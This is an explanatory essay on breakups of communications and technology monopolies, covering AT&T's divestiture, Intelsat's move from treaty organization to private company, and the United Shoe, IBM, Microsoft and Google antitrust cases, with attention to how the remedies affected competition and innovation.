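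Within a few years, new officials at the Justice Department wanted to remove many of the restrictions their predecessors had written, which shocked Greene. His long appointment as a judge allowed him to give the decree more continuity than the department that had won it. In May 1990, more than six years after the breakup, he was still resolving disputes about the regional companies' equal-access duties in *U.S. v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (Greene, 1990).

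### Dividing a million people and one network

The decree gave AT&T 18 months to separate the local companies. The text published by the Department of Justice required AT&T to transfer enough "facilities, personnel, systems, and rights to technical information" for them to operate on their own. AT&T filed its plan in December 1982, and Greene approved it in August 1983 after both sides had accepted six more changes. One change made AT&T responsible for any equal-access costs that the local companies had not recovered by 1994. Gilroy put the expected cost of the new equipment at about $2.5 billion.

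The local companies took about $115.5 billion of the system's $149.5 billion in assets and between 60 and 70 percent of its employees. Each of the seven regional companies started with $15 billion to $21 billion in assets and roughly 75,000 to 99,000 workers. AT&T shareholders received one share in each regional company for every ten AT&T shares they held. The planners also split the pension fund, and for one year employees could move between the new companies without losing credit for past service.

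Bell already had local companies with their own names and territories, so the planners had existing boundaries to follow, as the judges had in 1911. The network was harder to divide because some buildings and switches handled both local and long-distance calls, and the decree prohibited joint ownership. Greene had AT&T transfer shared assets to a local company if it was the main user. The other side could then lease capacity on them.

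The planners had to divide the research staff of Bell Labs. They moved the people who worked on local exchanges into a new organization, later called Bellcore, which the seven regional companies owned in equal shares. Bellcore expected to have about 8,000 employees by the end of 1984. AT&T kept the rest of Bell Labs, including basic research. It also had to give the local companies priority in research and manufacturing support until September 1987.

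People inside the company mattered more in this breakup than in Standard Oil's. Brown said that only insiders understood how hard it had been to finish the job in two years. Baxter had left the restructuring to AT&T because he was convinced its managers would do it much better than a court. However, employees carried out the breakup after the chairman had accepted it and did not force it. Their work is therefore better evidence that a complicated breakup needs willing staff than that staff can bring one about.

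The regional managers began to act against AT&T, their former parent, almost from the first day. This was surprising, because AT&T witnesses had compared the company to the Marine Corps, and Greene had expected the Bell culture to survive for a long time in the separated companies. Baxter recalled representatives of different local companies arguing with one another over territory before the court had entered the decree. The Standard companies had avoided competing for years after 1911, but the new Bell companies had separate managers with an immediate reason to disagree with AT&T, which was now their customer and supplier.

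### Prices and rivals after the breakup

Long-distance rates fell sharply and local rates rose. Brown had predicted that local rates would go up by 8 to 10 percent a year for four or five years, and he said this was about what happened. Competition doesn't fully explain these changes, because regulators were also removing the subsidy from long-distance callers to local customers. That would have lowered long-distance rates and raised local ones even if AT&T had kept its long-distance monopoly. Brown thought the breakup had brought most households and small businesses mainly expense and confusion.

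The new long-distance carriers got a network they could use. By 1989, MCI and US Sprint had laid 43,000 route miles of fiber-optic cable, and the regional companies had converted about 80 percent of their lines to equal access.

Western Electric's share of the telecommunications equipment that the Bell companies bought fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986, according to earlier research that Watzinger and Schnitzer cite. The number of American companies making telephone and telegraph apparatus rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987. These companies could already use Bell's older patents for free. After 1984 they could also sell to operating companies that no longer belonged to their largest competitor.

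The local monopoly survived, divided among seven companies. In 1989, Brown knew of no technology that could compete with them on a large scale within a decade, although Baxter had hopes for cellular telephones. The continued monopoly was part of the plan, because Baxter had never claimed that the breakup would bring competition to local service.

### Did the breakup increase innovation?

Many people feared that the breakup would ruin Bell Labs, whose researchers had invented the transistor and the solar cell. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared patenting in 232 groups of technologies related to telecommunications with patenting in 6,144 neighboring groups in the same 75 branches of the patent classification. They counted a group as related to telecommunications if Bell had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974.

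The two sets followed similar paths through the 1970s and then diverged. Between 1982 and 1990, American inventors filed about 19 percent more patents a year in the telecommunications groups than the comparison predicts (95 percent confidence interval, 7 to 31 percent), or roughly 1,065 extra patents a year. Companies outside the Bell System produced the increase, and about 63 percent of it came from firms that already held patents.

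Bell's own patenting fell. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared Bell with a mix of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, weighted to match Bell's patent counts before the breakup. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this benchmark, a drop of 24 percent, but about 16 more a year that ranked among the most cited tenth in their field. AT&T's spending on Bell Labs also rose, from about $2 billion a year at the breakup to $2.7 billion in 1988.

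New telecommunications technology might have produced much the same pattern without a breakup. The FCC had loosened its rules on data services in 1980, and software became patentable in 1981. When Watzinger and Schnitzer excluded software and data patents, the increase was still 16 percent. They also found that telecommunications companies outside Bell raised their research spending from about 4 percent of sales to about 6 percent in 1983, so the extra patents probably weren't just a change in filing habits. Their method cannot rule out other changes that affected only telecommunications then. It also measures the effect of the whole settlement, including AT&T's release from the 1956 restrictions, rather than the separation alone.

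The answering machine suggests how one company's control could hold back an invention. Clarence Hickman developed one at Bell Labs in 1934, but AT&T's management kept it secret because customers might use the telephone less if they feared being recorded. AT&T was protecting its existing business, whereas Standard Oil's headquarters had turned down the Burton cracking process because of the technical risk.

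Watzinger and Schnitzer also applied their method to Standard Oil and found that patenting in oil-related technologies rose by about 15 percent after 1911. Taylor had found no such effect in the first decade. The newer study has a better comparison group, but its estimate may include some of the effect of the car boom.

### The 1996 Act and the mergers

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 targeted the local monopolies that the 1982 decree had left in place. It made the regional companies share essential parts of their networks with newcomers at a fair price, so a new telephone company could sign up customers without first building a complete network. It also ended the court's supervision and let the regional companies apply to enter the long-distance market. EFF credits the sharing rules with the rapid appearance of thousands of local internet providers.

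The rules did not last. EFF says that the regional companies had allies in Congress and the statehouses, and that federal and state governments began around 2001 to gradually weaken the sharing duties and the limits on mergers. EFF favors strong sharing rules, so its account leaves out the opposing argument that companies invest less in networks they have to share with competitors.

Southwestern Bell, by then called SBC, bought Pacific Telesis and Ameritech in the late 1990s. In 2005 it bought AT&T, its former parent, and took its name. It bought BellSouth a year later. Bell Atlantic merged with NYNEX and became Verizon. Four of the seven regional companies and the old long-distance business ended up with one owner, so the Bell System recombined more thoroughly than Standard Oil did.

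The new AT&T didn't recover the old monopoly. It had to compete with Verizon, cable companies and other wireless carriers, and it had no Western Electric, because the old AT&T had spun off its equipment business as Lucent in 1996. But local competition remained limited in places. During the antitrust suits against Google and Facebook, EFF wrote that most Americans had only one choice of provider for fast broadband.

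### Would equal access have been enough?

Crandall accepts that the AT&T breakup did some good, which he doesn't say of any other big divestiture. But in *Costly Exercises in Futility* (2003), he argues that the government could have avoided the breakup if the FCC had simply required AT&T to give all long-distance carriers equal access to its local facilities.

This is a serious objection, because the breakup and the equal-access duty came in the same decree and nobody can measure their effects separately. The duty may account for much of the combined effect. Baxter himself thought AT&T might, in theory, have avoided the breakup by offering everybody equal connections early on. He doubted that any company in its position would have done so, since it would have been helping competitors take its customers. Brown replied that AT&T had been working on equal access for years before the settlement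 and that the hardware and software took a long time to develop.

Brown's reply gives reason to doubt that the rule would have been simple. It had to cover the quality of connections, prices, ordering, technical standards and the number of digits a customer dialed. Even the regional companies, which had no long-distance business between the local areas to protect, needed years and a judge's supervision to carry it out. An undivided AT&T would have had a reason to delay at every step, as it had with its protective connecting arrangement after Carterfone. Greene thought the FCC's failure to control this kind of behavior had led to the lawsuit.

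Crandall's proposed rule also covers only long distance. It would not have given the operating companies any reason to stop buying from Western Electric, and the free patents under the 1956 decree had already done little to help manufacturers whose main potential customer belonged to their rival. A determined FCC might have opened long distance without a breakup, given enough time. But opening the equipment market would have required a second set of rules about whom Bell could buy from, and Brown's managers had called something close to that a quagmire.

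## How did Intelsat lose its monopoly and become a private company?

In the summer of 1960, AT&T told the FCC that it planned to build a worldwide satellite network, which could have extended the Bell monopoly into space. The American government instead set up Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, which owned the satellites that carried telephone calls and television between continents. Governments joined by treaty, and each named a telephone company or agency to invest and vote on its behalf. Most of these "signatories", such as France Telecom, were state-owned.

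Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, proposes Intelsat as a model for an international AI project. It concentrates on Intelsat's early years and discusses its privatization only briefly. Treaties, statutes and US government reports cover the later history in more detail.

### An American company in charge

The American signatory was a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT). COMSAT (1978) says it was formed on February 1, 1963, under a law Congress had passed the previous August. Telephone and telegraph companies could hold half of its shares and the public the other half, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

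The US government had several reasons for not leaving satellite communications to AT&T. It wanted to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did, but most of the profitable telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe. AT&T was also working on medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky and need expensive ground stations to track them. The government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and can serve a wide area with simpler equipment. Some officials also disliked the idea of another monopoly, although the system they created became one.

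In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966). Each member's votes matched its share of the investment, which the negotiators had based on expected use. The United States made the most international calls, so COMSAT, which held the American share, started with about 60 percent. That share would shrink as more countries joined, but the newcomers together could hold at most 17 percent. Forethought calculates that the American share could not fall below 50.5 percent.

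COMSAT still needed partners for fourteen kinds of important decision, which required at least 12.5 percentage points more of the vote than the largest member held. This rule gave COMSAT a veto, but it also needed some European votes because Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 points. If the Europeans held up a budget, a contract, a launch or the choice of the first global satellites for sixty days, the required margin fell to 8.5 points, and COMSAT could go ahead with just Canada, Japan and Australia. The members settled most questions unanimously.

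COMSAT also managed the system. It picked the contractors and signed the contracts in its own name, although those worth more than $500,000 needed the members' approval. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969.

### The promise to renegotiate

The 1964 agreement included a timetable for its own replacement. The members' committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1, 1969. The United States then had three months to call a conference, and the governments would aim to have new terms in force by January 1, 1970. The new terms had to protect the members' investments and let every member help set general policy.

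American negotiators expected the permanent terms to be worse for them. The United States was far ahead in satellite technology, but everyone assumed its lead would shrink and Europe would bargain from a stronger position later. The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded that they didn't have the technology. So COMSAT got control for the first years in exchange for a promise to Europe about the years after that.

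This suited Washington because the decisions it cared about most came early. It wanted a quick success in the space race, and it wanted satellites in service before new transatlantic cables made them less profitable. It also wanted to choose the type of satellite, which would determine whether poorer countries could afford to connect. Once the geostationary system was running, American control mattered less.

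However, the interim agreement had target dates but no expiry date, and it stayed in force until something replaced it, so COMSAT would keep its votes and its job as manager if the talks failed. Governments met in three conferences between 1969 and 1971 and made progress only after Japan and Australia proposed a compromise. The new treaty took effect on February 12, 1973, three years behind schedule.

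The United States could have delayed the treaty for longer. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) required the support of two-thirds of the interim members, which together had to hold at least two-thirds of the investment shares. COMSAT held more than half of the shares, so the other members could not have replaced the interim agreement without American consent.

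Washington consented anyway, probably because it still needed the countries it had made the promise to. Satellites were of little use without ground stations, and foreign governments decided who could build them on their territory. Governments also allocated radio frequencies collectively, with one vote per country. Any member could leave Intelsat on three months' notice. If the United States could have run a global system without foreign ground stations and frequencies, it would have had much less reason to honor an agreement that let it delay indefinitely.

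### What the 1973 treaty changed

| | 1964 interim terms | 1973 permanent terms |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | COMSAT | Intelsat's own staff, after a transition that ended in 1979 |
| American vote | At least 50.5 percent | No more than 40 percent |
| American veto over important decisions | Yes | Not if all but three governors agreed |
| Separate international systems | Not allowed | Allowed after consultation with Intelsat |

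A board of about twenty governors now ran the organization. Each governor's votes depended on how much international traffic the members he represented sent through the system. If a governor's share of the votes exceeded 40 percent, the board divided the excess equally among the other governors.

A major decision could pass in two ways. At least four governors with two-thirds of the votes could approve it, so a member with 40 percent could block it. But all the governors except three could also approve it, however many votes those three had, so the United States could lose even with the largest permitted vote. Its share kept falling as other countries used the satellites more. Goodale, in *The New Cable-TV Act*, puts COMSAT's vote at 24 percent by the mid-1980s.

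The treaty took control of the monopoly away from one country and divided it among many, but it did not break up Intelsat or give it a competitor. It therefore passes the first of the four tests of success but not the second. The provision on separate systems did more to weaken the monopoly itself. A government that wanted to set up an international system outside Intelsat had to consult the organization about technical interference and economic harm. An assembly of all member governments then made a recommendation, but the country could go ahead regardless.

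### How competitors got into orbit

Canada launched a domestic communications satellite in 1972, and the United States followed two years later. Regional systems took longer, partly because Western European countries had no rocket of their own. The American government had banned the use of American rockets in 1965 for communications satellites outside Intelsat, although France and Germany launched a regional satellite on one in 1974. Europe developed the Ariane rocket in 1979, and Eutelsat, a European organization, opened the first working regional system in 1982. The Soviet Union had started a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it remained small.

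Calls and broadcasts between continents still depended on Intelsat, the only satellite operator that could reach every part of the world. *The Great Satellite Shootout* (Regulation, 1985) describes COMSAT as American telephone companies' only link to international satellite traffic.

In 1983 several private American companies asked the FCC for licenses to compete with Intelsat. The Reagan administration had the FCC hold the applications while officials argued about what to do. The administration did not need a new law to allow competition, because the US Congress (1962) had allowed additional satellite systems if they were "required in the national interest". On November 28, 1984, Reagan (1984) declared in *Presidential Determination No. 85-2* that such systems met this condition, and promised to consult Intelsat about each one.

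The government at first limited the new companies to private networks for particular customers, with no connection to the public telephone system, and each company needed permission from at least one foreign government. Intelsat kept the telephone traffic that made up its main business. The FCC began to grant conditional approvals in July 1985, and in 1988 PanAmSat became the first company to launch satellites for a competing global system.

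The president's decision mattered because technology and demand had changed. In *Market Developments in the Global Satellite Services Industry*, a Government Accountability Office (GAO) statement to Congress, Hecker (2005) explains that governments originally protected Intelsat because a global system was risky and expensive to build. By the 1980s, satellite equipment cost less and demand for communications had grown, so private companies could afford to try. Competition required both cheaper satellites and permission. In 1964, even European governments with strong reasons to build a rival system could not do so. The 1983 applicants had a business plan but still had to wait for the president.

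Fiber-optic cables did not need Intelsat's permission because the treaty's consultation procedure covered only satellites. The first transatlantic fiber cable opened in 1988. Over the following decade, cables took most of the ordinary telephone traffic between the places they connected, and Intelsat turned to other services and to regions without cables. Intelsat would have lost this traffic, its most important business, even if a government had refused to license PanAmSat.

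### Why members stopped defending the organization

Intelsat still had advantages that private companies lacked. It was immune from lawsuits and often paid no tax in the countries where it operated. Many of its signatories were also the regulators who decided which satellite companies could enter their country, and as part-owners of Intelsat they had a reason to turn its competitors away. By the mid-1990s the new companies were arguing that competition would never be fair until Intelsat became a private firm.

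People inside Intelsat wanted change for a different reason. More than a hundred countries had a say in its decisions, and managers thought this made it too slow to keep up with private competitors.

Intelsat's pricing rules had also become a burden. The treaty required it to charge all customers the same rate for the same type of service. This had helped poorer countries, whose routes carried little traffic and would otherwise have been expensive. AT&T's long-distance charges had helped local telephone customers in much the same way. When competition forced Intelsat to cut prices on busy routes, it had to cut them everywhere. Richer members became less willing to support uniform rates. With the Cold War over, the United States also had less reason to win friends by giving other countries cheap communications.

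### The path to privatization

In 1998 Intelsat transferred five satellites to New Skies Satellites, a new Dutch company meant to compete with it. (GAO dates the company to about a year before Intelsat's privatization in 2001, but the American privatization law had a special deadline for a spin-off created before 1999, which fits the 1998 date.) In 1999 Intelsat announced that it would become a private corporation.

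The *Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act*, known as the ORBIT Act, became law only after that, on March 17, 2000. Congress couldn't dissolve an international organization by statute, so it used access to the American market as leverage. It wanted Intelsat to privatize by April 1, 2001. After that date, the FCC had to restrict or refuse Intelsat's licenses in the United States if it found that the privatization would harm competition there. These limits did not apply to ordinary telephone calls, occasional television broadcasts, or services that American security agencies needed.

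The law also restricted Intelsat before the deadline. Until it privatized, Intelsat could not offer Americans certain new services, including television broadcast directly to homes, and the United States would oppose its requests for orbital positions to provide them. This gave the members a reason to privatize quickly even if they doubted the FCC would ever cut off an organization that American companies relied on.

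To pass the FCC's test, the new company had to meet several conditions:

- It had to give up Intelsat's immunities, tax privileges and preferential access to orbital positions.
- Most of its directors had to be independent of the former signatories.
- It had to sell shares to the public, so that the signatories would own much less of it.
- It could not merge with New Skies for eleven years.

Other governments resented the law. In August 2000 the European Commission questioned whether the law was compatible with American trade commitments, and warned that the European Union (EU) might bring a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) if the United States used it against European interests. The EU brought no case, because Intelsat adopted a plan that satisfied the FCC.

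On July 18, 2001, more than three months after the date in the statute, Intelsat moved nearly all of its assets and debts to Intelsat, Ltd., a Bermuda holding company with an American subsidiary. The FCC had approved the plan two months earlier. Each signatory received shares in proportion to its investment in the old organization.

According to GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), former signatories owned 86.1 percent of the new company on its first day. Comsat, by then a subsidiary of the defense contractor Lockheed Martin, had the largest share at 21.8 percent, followed by India's Videsh Sanchar Nigam at 5.4 percent. Standard Oil's owners had also kept their proportional shares after the 1911 breakup, but Intelsat's owners were also its customers, and some belonged to governments that decided whether its competitors could operate.

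The member governments kept a small treaty body under the full name International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO). It monitors whether the company maintains worldwide connections and honors its promises to countries that are poor or have few telephone lines and depend heavily on its satellites. The amended treaty, published by Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs (2009), calls these promises the "Lifeline Connectivity Obligation". The ORBIT Act barred any intergovernmental organization from owning part of the company, so ITSO could supervise these duties but could not use a shareholding to enforce them.

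### Private owners, bankruptcy and SES

The FCC and Congress repeatedly postponed the public share sale past the date Congress had originally set, at first because of poor market conditions. Intelsat registered for a sale in March 2004 but withdrew two months later. That August, its board agreed to sell the whole business to four private investors. In October, a new law let Intelsat skip the public sale if it had sufficiently reduced the signatories' ownership in another way. The investors completed their purchase on January 28, 2005, and an Intelsat official told GAO that none of the former signatories still had a stake.

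Former signatories still owned 76.6 percent of Intelsat in May 2004, nearly three years after privatization, though GAO noted that the figure dropped to 54.8 percent if Comsat was excluded because it had a new parent. A private buyout later separated Intelsat from its former members more completely than the law had required.

The ban on merging with New Skies did not last either, as Congress repealed it in July 2005, four years into its eleven-year term. Satellite Today (2005) reported an analyst's view that only ordinary antitrust rules now limited dealings between the two companies. The FCC later noted that Congress had removed other restrictions on the successor companies at the same time and asked for an annual report on competition in satellite services.

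Intelsat bought its first global satellite competitor, PanAmSat, in 2006. Another private equity firm, BC Partners, took control in 2008, and the company sold shares to the public in 2013. It carried heavy debts from the buyouts and acquisitions, and in May 2020 it filed for bankruptcy protection in the United States, owing nearly $15 billion. It emerged in 2022 after creditors agreed to cancel much of the debt.

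SES, a satellite company based in Luxembourg, completed its purchase of Intelsat in July 2025. In 2006 SES had bought New Skies, which was spun off from Intelsat to compete with it, so the 2025 purchase put Intelsat, New Skies and PanAmSat under one owner. In 2004, SES's American subsidiary complained to GAO that customers might stay with Intelsat because their equipment worked only with Intelsat's satellites.

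The pieces of Intelsat recombined, as the Bell companies had, without restoring the old monopoly. SES had to compete with fiber-optic cables, other satellite operators and SpaceX's Starlink, which had thousands of satellites in low orbit. But the 2006 and 2025 mergers reduced competition among companies with large geostationary satellites. Congress had removed its specific protection against one such merger long before it was due to expire.

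### Did privatization end the monopoly?

Intelsat became a private company mostly after it had lost its monopoly. It lost its protection from private American competitors in 1984, while it was still a treaty organization. By the 2001 transfer to a private company, PanAmSat had been launching satellites for thirteen years, other global competitors had entered during the 1990s, and cables had taken much of the telephone traffic. The transfer created no new satellite company, and New Skies had started with only five satellites.

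Privatization removed some of Intelsat's remaining advantages. The company lost its legal immunity and became subject to tax. After the 2005 buyout, its competitors no longer had to ask permission from regulators who partly owned Intelsat. Intelsat had already lost its worldwide monopoly, but these changes reduced its power to keep competitors out of particular countries.

How much difference they made is harder to establish. In 2004, GAO asked five satellite companies and six scholars and lawyers about access to markets outside the United States. All five companies and four of the experts said access had improved over the previous decade, but most interviewees credited WTO agreements and the privatization of national telephone companies. Only one company thought the ORBIT Act itself had helped, because it had weakened the ownership ties between foreign telephone companies and Intelsat. GAO's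 sample was small, and the companies were commenting on a law that affected their own business. The interviews also took place before the buyout, when the former signatories still owned most of Intelsat, so they can't show what happened once those ties were gone.

*Shark Attack in Space* (2003), a commentary in Satellite Today, went further, calling the ORBIT Act xenophobic and arguing that much of what it demanded would have happened anyway. The timing partly supports that argument. Intelsat announced its decision to privatize in 1999, before Congress acted, and Inmarsat, a similar treaty organization for ships, privatized nearly a year before the law passed. But Intelsat's announcement did not settle how independent the company would be or which privileges it would keep. The act set terms on both, and Intelsat had a strong reason to accept them because it wanted to keep and expand its business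 in the United States.

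## Why did other attempts to break up technology firms fail or stop short?

Intelsat's rivals already had satellites in orbit when it became a private company, and American courts have often acted just as late. Several antitrust suits against technology companies ended after the market had changed. In others, a judge found that the company held an illegal monopoly but declined to break it up.

### United Shoe Machinery and the milder remedy

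In 1947 the Justice Department sued United Shoe Machinery, which made most of the machines in American shoe factories and offered many of them only for lease. The department said the leases kept smaller manufacturers out and held back trade in used machines. It won in 1953, but the judge declined to split the company in three. He instead made United offer its machines for sale on terms comparable to its leases, limited leases to five years, made the company license its patents for a reasonable royalty, and stopped it from buying other makers of shoe machinery.

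Judge Wyzanski later wrote in *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corporation* (1967) that he had expected these terms to reduce United's power over ten years, but not to end it unless a strong outsider entered the business. He had not imposed stronger terms partly because United had used no predatory tactics and owed much of its position to good machines and service.

The decree did roughly what he expected. United's share of the market fell from at least 85 percent to about 62 percent in 1963. Its revenue from leases and sales dropped from $32 million to $24 million between 1955 and 1963, while its twelve main American competitors doubled theirs. Factories bought more than 53,000 machines they had been leasing, and an active second-hand market developed. Fifty-six companies entered the business, but none offered a wide range of machines. United supplied 115 types on its current terms,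 while its nearest listed rival supplied 22 and most of the others supplied only one.

New technology, rather than the decree, caused some of this decline. Factories were gluing and molding shoes that they had once stitched or nailed, and United was much weaker in the newer methods. The older methods, for which United offered over 90 percent of the machine types, shrank from 55 percent of that part of the market in 1950 to a third in 1963.

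In 1965 the government asked for a split into two companies. Wyzanski refused, though he conceded that it "may have been an error" not to dissolve United in 1953. He thought he could change the decree only if something unforeseen had happened, and nothing had. The Supreme Court remarked that "A decade is enough" when it reversed him in 1968.

The two sides then agreed on a divestiture. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Supplemental Judgment* (1969) gave United two years to give up machine models that had earned it $8.5 million the previous year, enough to cut its market share to 33 percent or less. The judgment divided the product line but not United's single plant. A buyer could get the tools and designs for a model, the machines already on lease, and the patents. United also had to train the buyer's staff for up to two years if asked, and generally could not sell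 an equivalent machine for five years.

The 1969 judgment came 22 years after the original complaint. By then, Crandall writes, American shoemaking had begun a long decline, and a larger company eventually bought United. He sees no evidence that either decree affected prices. Still, the judgment shows that a court can divide a company without dividing its factory if the designs and know-how can be transferred to someone else.

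Wyzanski believed that a challenger needed only enough money to enter the markets United still dominated, and that none had appeared because the returns were poor. In the aluminum industry, the government equipped the challengers itself. It sued Alcoa in 1937, when the company was the only American producer of primary aluminum, but the court declined to break it up. According to Crandall, one reason was that the government had built aluminum plants during the Second World War and sold them to two newcomers, Kaiser and Reynolds. Alcoa lost its monopoly without giving up a plant, although Crandall thinks competition did not affect prices until the late 1950s, when the market could support six producers.

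### IBM's thirteen years

The Justice Department sued IBM in January 1969, in the last days of Lyndon Johnson's presidency, and asked the court to split the company into several competitors. The trial did not start until 1975 and had not produced a verdict by January 1982, under Ronald Reagan, the fourth president after Johnson. That month William Baxter, the official who negotiated the Bell settlement, concluded that the case had no merit and dropped it.

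In 1982, IBM still dominated mainframes, the large machines the suit was mainly about, and its worst losses came a decade later. Crandall's view that the market had already made the dispute irrelevant therefore overstates IBM's decline. But a breakup designed around the computer business of 1969 would have made little sense by 1982, and the government would have had to prove much of its case again for a different market.

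Some people credit the suit with helping to create the independent software industry. IBM used to include software and support in the price of its computers, so software companies had to compete with products customers thought of as free. In June 1969, five months after the government sued, IBM announced that it would start charging separately for much of its software and support.

IBM was planning to charge separately for software before the suit, so the timing doesn't show that the suit caused the change. Software was becoming expensive to write and maintain, which gave the company a commercial reason to charge for it. But the government was already investigating IBM, and the company's own lawyers worried that bundling was illegal. The threat of a case probably did push IBM toward the decision, but the twelve and a half years of litigation came too late to influence it.

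### The order to split Microsoft

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998 for illegally protecting Windows, the operating system on most personal computers. In June 2000 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered the company to split in two. One successor would own Windows and the other nearly everything else, including the Office programs and the Internet Explorer browser.

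The plan to split Microsoft was meant to help other operating systems compete. Few people would buy one that could not run the programs they needed, and Microsoft had little reason to write programs for its rivals' systems. An independent applications company would want to sell to everybody. Disruptive Competition Project's *The Great Antitrust Breakup*, a blog post that opposes most breakups, recounts this argument before rejecting it.

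A federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, threw out the order on June 28, 2001. All the judges agreed that Microsoft had illegally maintained its Windows monopoly, but they found serious faults in how Jackson had chosen the remedy:

- He had held no hearing on it, although Microsoft named 23 people who would have disputed the government's claims. Jackson thought predictions about a breakup were of little use and that only experience could settle the matter.
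- He had explained his reasons in four paragraphs, none of which said how the split would restore competition.
- He had based the order on three violations. The appeals court upheld only one, rejected another and sent the third back for more work, so nobody knew whether he would have ordered the same remedy for the one that was left.

The appeals court also took the case away from Jackson, who had secretly given interviews to journalists during the trial.

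A new judge could have fixed all of this by holding a proper hearing, but two other instructions from the appeals court were harder to overcome. The judge had to consider Microsoft's argument that it was a unitary company, meaning it had grown as a single business and had no natural lines of division. The judge also had to look for a clear causal connection between Microsoft's illegal acts and its market power before ordering a remedy as drastic as divestiture.

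A software company has few factories or territories to divide. Usman's law review comment *Breaking Up Big Tech* points to the difficulty of allocating trade secrets and licenses, and to the contracts and disputes between the successor companies afterward. Microsoft's two halves would have needed to cooperate constantly, since Office ran on Windows. The planners of the Bell breakup did divide a research laboratory and shared switching centers, but AT&T's managers did most of that work, while Microsoft's managers were fighting the order.

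No court decided whether Microsoft was too unified to split. In September 2001, eight months after George W. Bush became president, the Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek a breakup. In November it settled for rules on Microsoft's conduct, including a duty to share communications protocols. The election probably made a difference, but Picker (2001), in *Pursuing a Remedy in Microsoft*, notes that by July the government and the states had already decided not to take the appeals court's ruling to the Supreme Court. A different administration might also have settled after that ruling.

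Most personal computers still ran Windows years after the settlement. Microsoft lost ground in computing as a whole, as Apple and Google overtook it in phones, a market that barely existed when Jackson wrote his order. The Disruptive Competition Project reports that by 2015 Microsoft's software ranked third on newly shipped devices, counting phones and tablets, and concludes that the market had not needed a breakup. The figure doesn't quite support that conclusion, because the court had found a monopoly in operating systems for personal computers. The settlement may have made Microsoft more careful about using Windows against newcomers on the internet, but there is no good way to measure that.

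### Google search and the Chrome browser

In October 2020, the Justice Department sued Google over the contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that the contracts had illegally protected a monopoly. Nylen's *Google to appeal U.S. court ruling of illegal monopoly in search* reports that Google was paying more than $20 billion a year for them. The government wanted the company to sell its Chrome browser and possibly its Android phone software.

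Mehta rejected both sales in September 2025. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors and supply them with search results. Google could keep paying Apple and others to make it the default, but the deals had to come up for bidding every year.

Part of Mehta's reasoning followed from the Microsoft case. Google had used contracts to shut out its rivals, and had not used its ownership of Chrome or Android to impose those contracts, so a forced sale went beyond the violation. The other part concerned generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, which write answers to users' questions. No witness at the 2023 trial had described these systems as a near-term threat to search, but they were a main subject of the 2025 remedies hearing. Mehta thought AI companies had a better chance against Google than any ordinary search engine had had for years,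 and he was reluctant to rearrange a market that was changing so quickly.

He also saw a risk that Google would buy the same advantage for its own AI products. Verdict's *US government appeals remedy in Google search antitrust case* reports that his order therefore covers those products too. The new technology counted against a breakup, but it also led him to extend the conduct rules to a market where nobody had yet proved a violation.

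Shares of Alphabet, Google's parent, rose 56 percent between the September ruling and the company's notice of appeal in January 2026. Investors were evidently not worried about the remedy, but Nylen reports that they also saw Google taking the lead in AI, so the increase is weak evidence of how they viewed the ruling itself.

In February, the Justice Department and most of the states also appealed. The remedies took effect that month, but by late May Google had still not had to share any data. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) explains that a technical committee had yet to work out the license terms, the privacy safeguards, or which companies counted as competitors. Google was also asking the appeals court to exclude AI companies such as OpenAI from receiving the data, because their products did not exist during the period the lawsuit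 covered. In November, the committee told Mehta that Google could supply search results to AI companies while blocking their use for "grounding", or basing a model's answers on them, according to Koenig's *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (2026).

The payments to Apple are the other main issue on appeal. The states argue that if Google can still pay to be the default, it will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The argument has some force, because a company with most of the search market earns more from each default position than a small rival could, so it can outbid the rival every year. The D.C. Circuit has scheduled oral arguments for January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

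### Google's advertising exchange

A second federal case against Google, filed in January 2023, concerned the software that places advertisements on websites. A publisher uses an ad server to decide which advertisement to show, and an ad exchange runs a rapid auction among advertisers. Google owns the leading ad server and the leading ad exchange. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolized both markets and tied the two products together.

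The government asked the court to make Google sell its ad exchange, AdX, and possibly its ad server later. This looked easier than dividing Microsoft. National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* traces both products to acquisitions, beginning with Google's purchase of DoubleClick in 2008. But Google combined them under one interface for publishers in 2018. A company can make itself harder to divide by merging the businesses it buys, and it has years to do so before a court examines the result.

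Brinkema refused to order the sale on September 2, 2026. She applied the test from the Microsoft case and found the link between Google's illegal conduct and its monopoly too weak, because lawful advantages had also contributed. She accepted that a divestiture sounded simple in theory but thought the real one would be "incredibly messy and highly risky" (National Law Review, *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case*). The government argued that nobody could trust Google to run the exchange fairly, much as Jackson had complained about Microsoft, but Brinkema held that a lack of trust was not enough to justify a sale.

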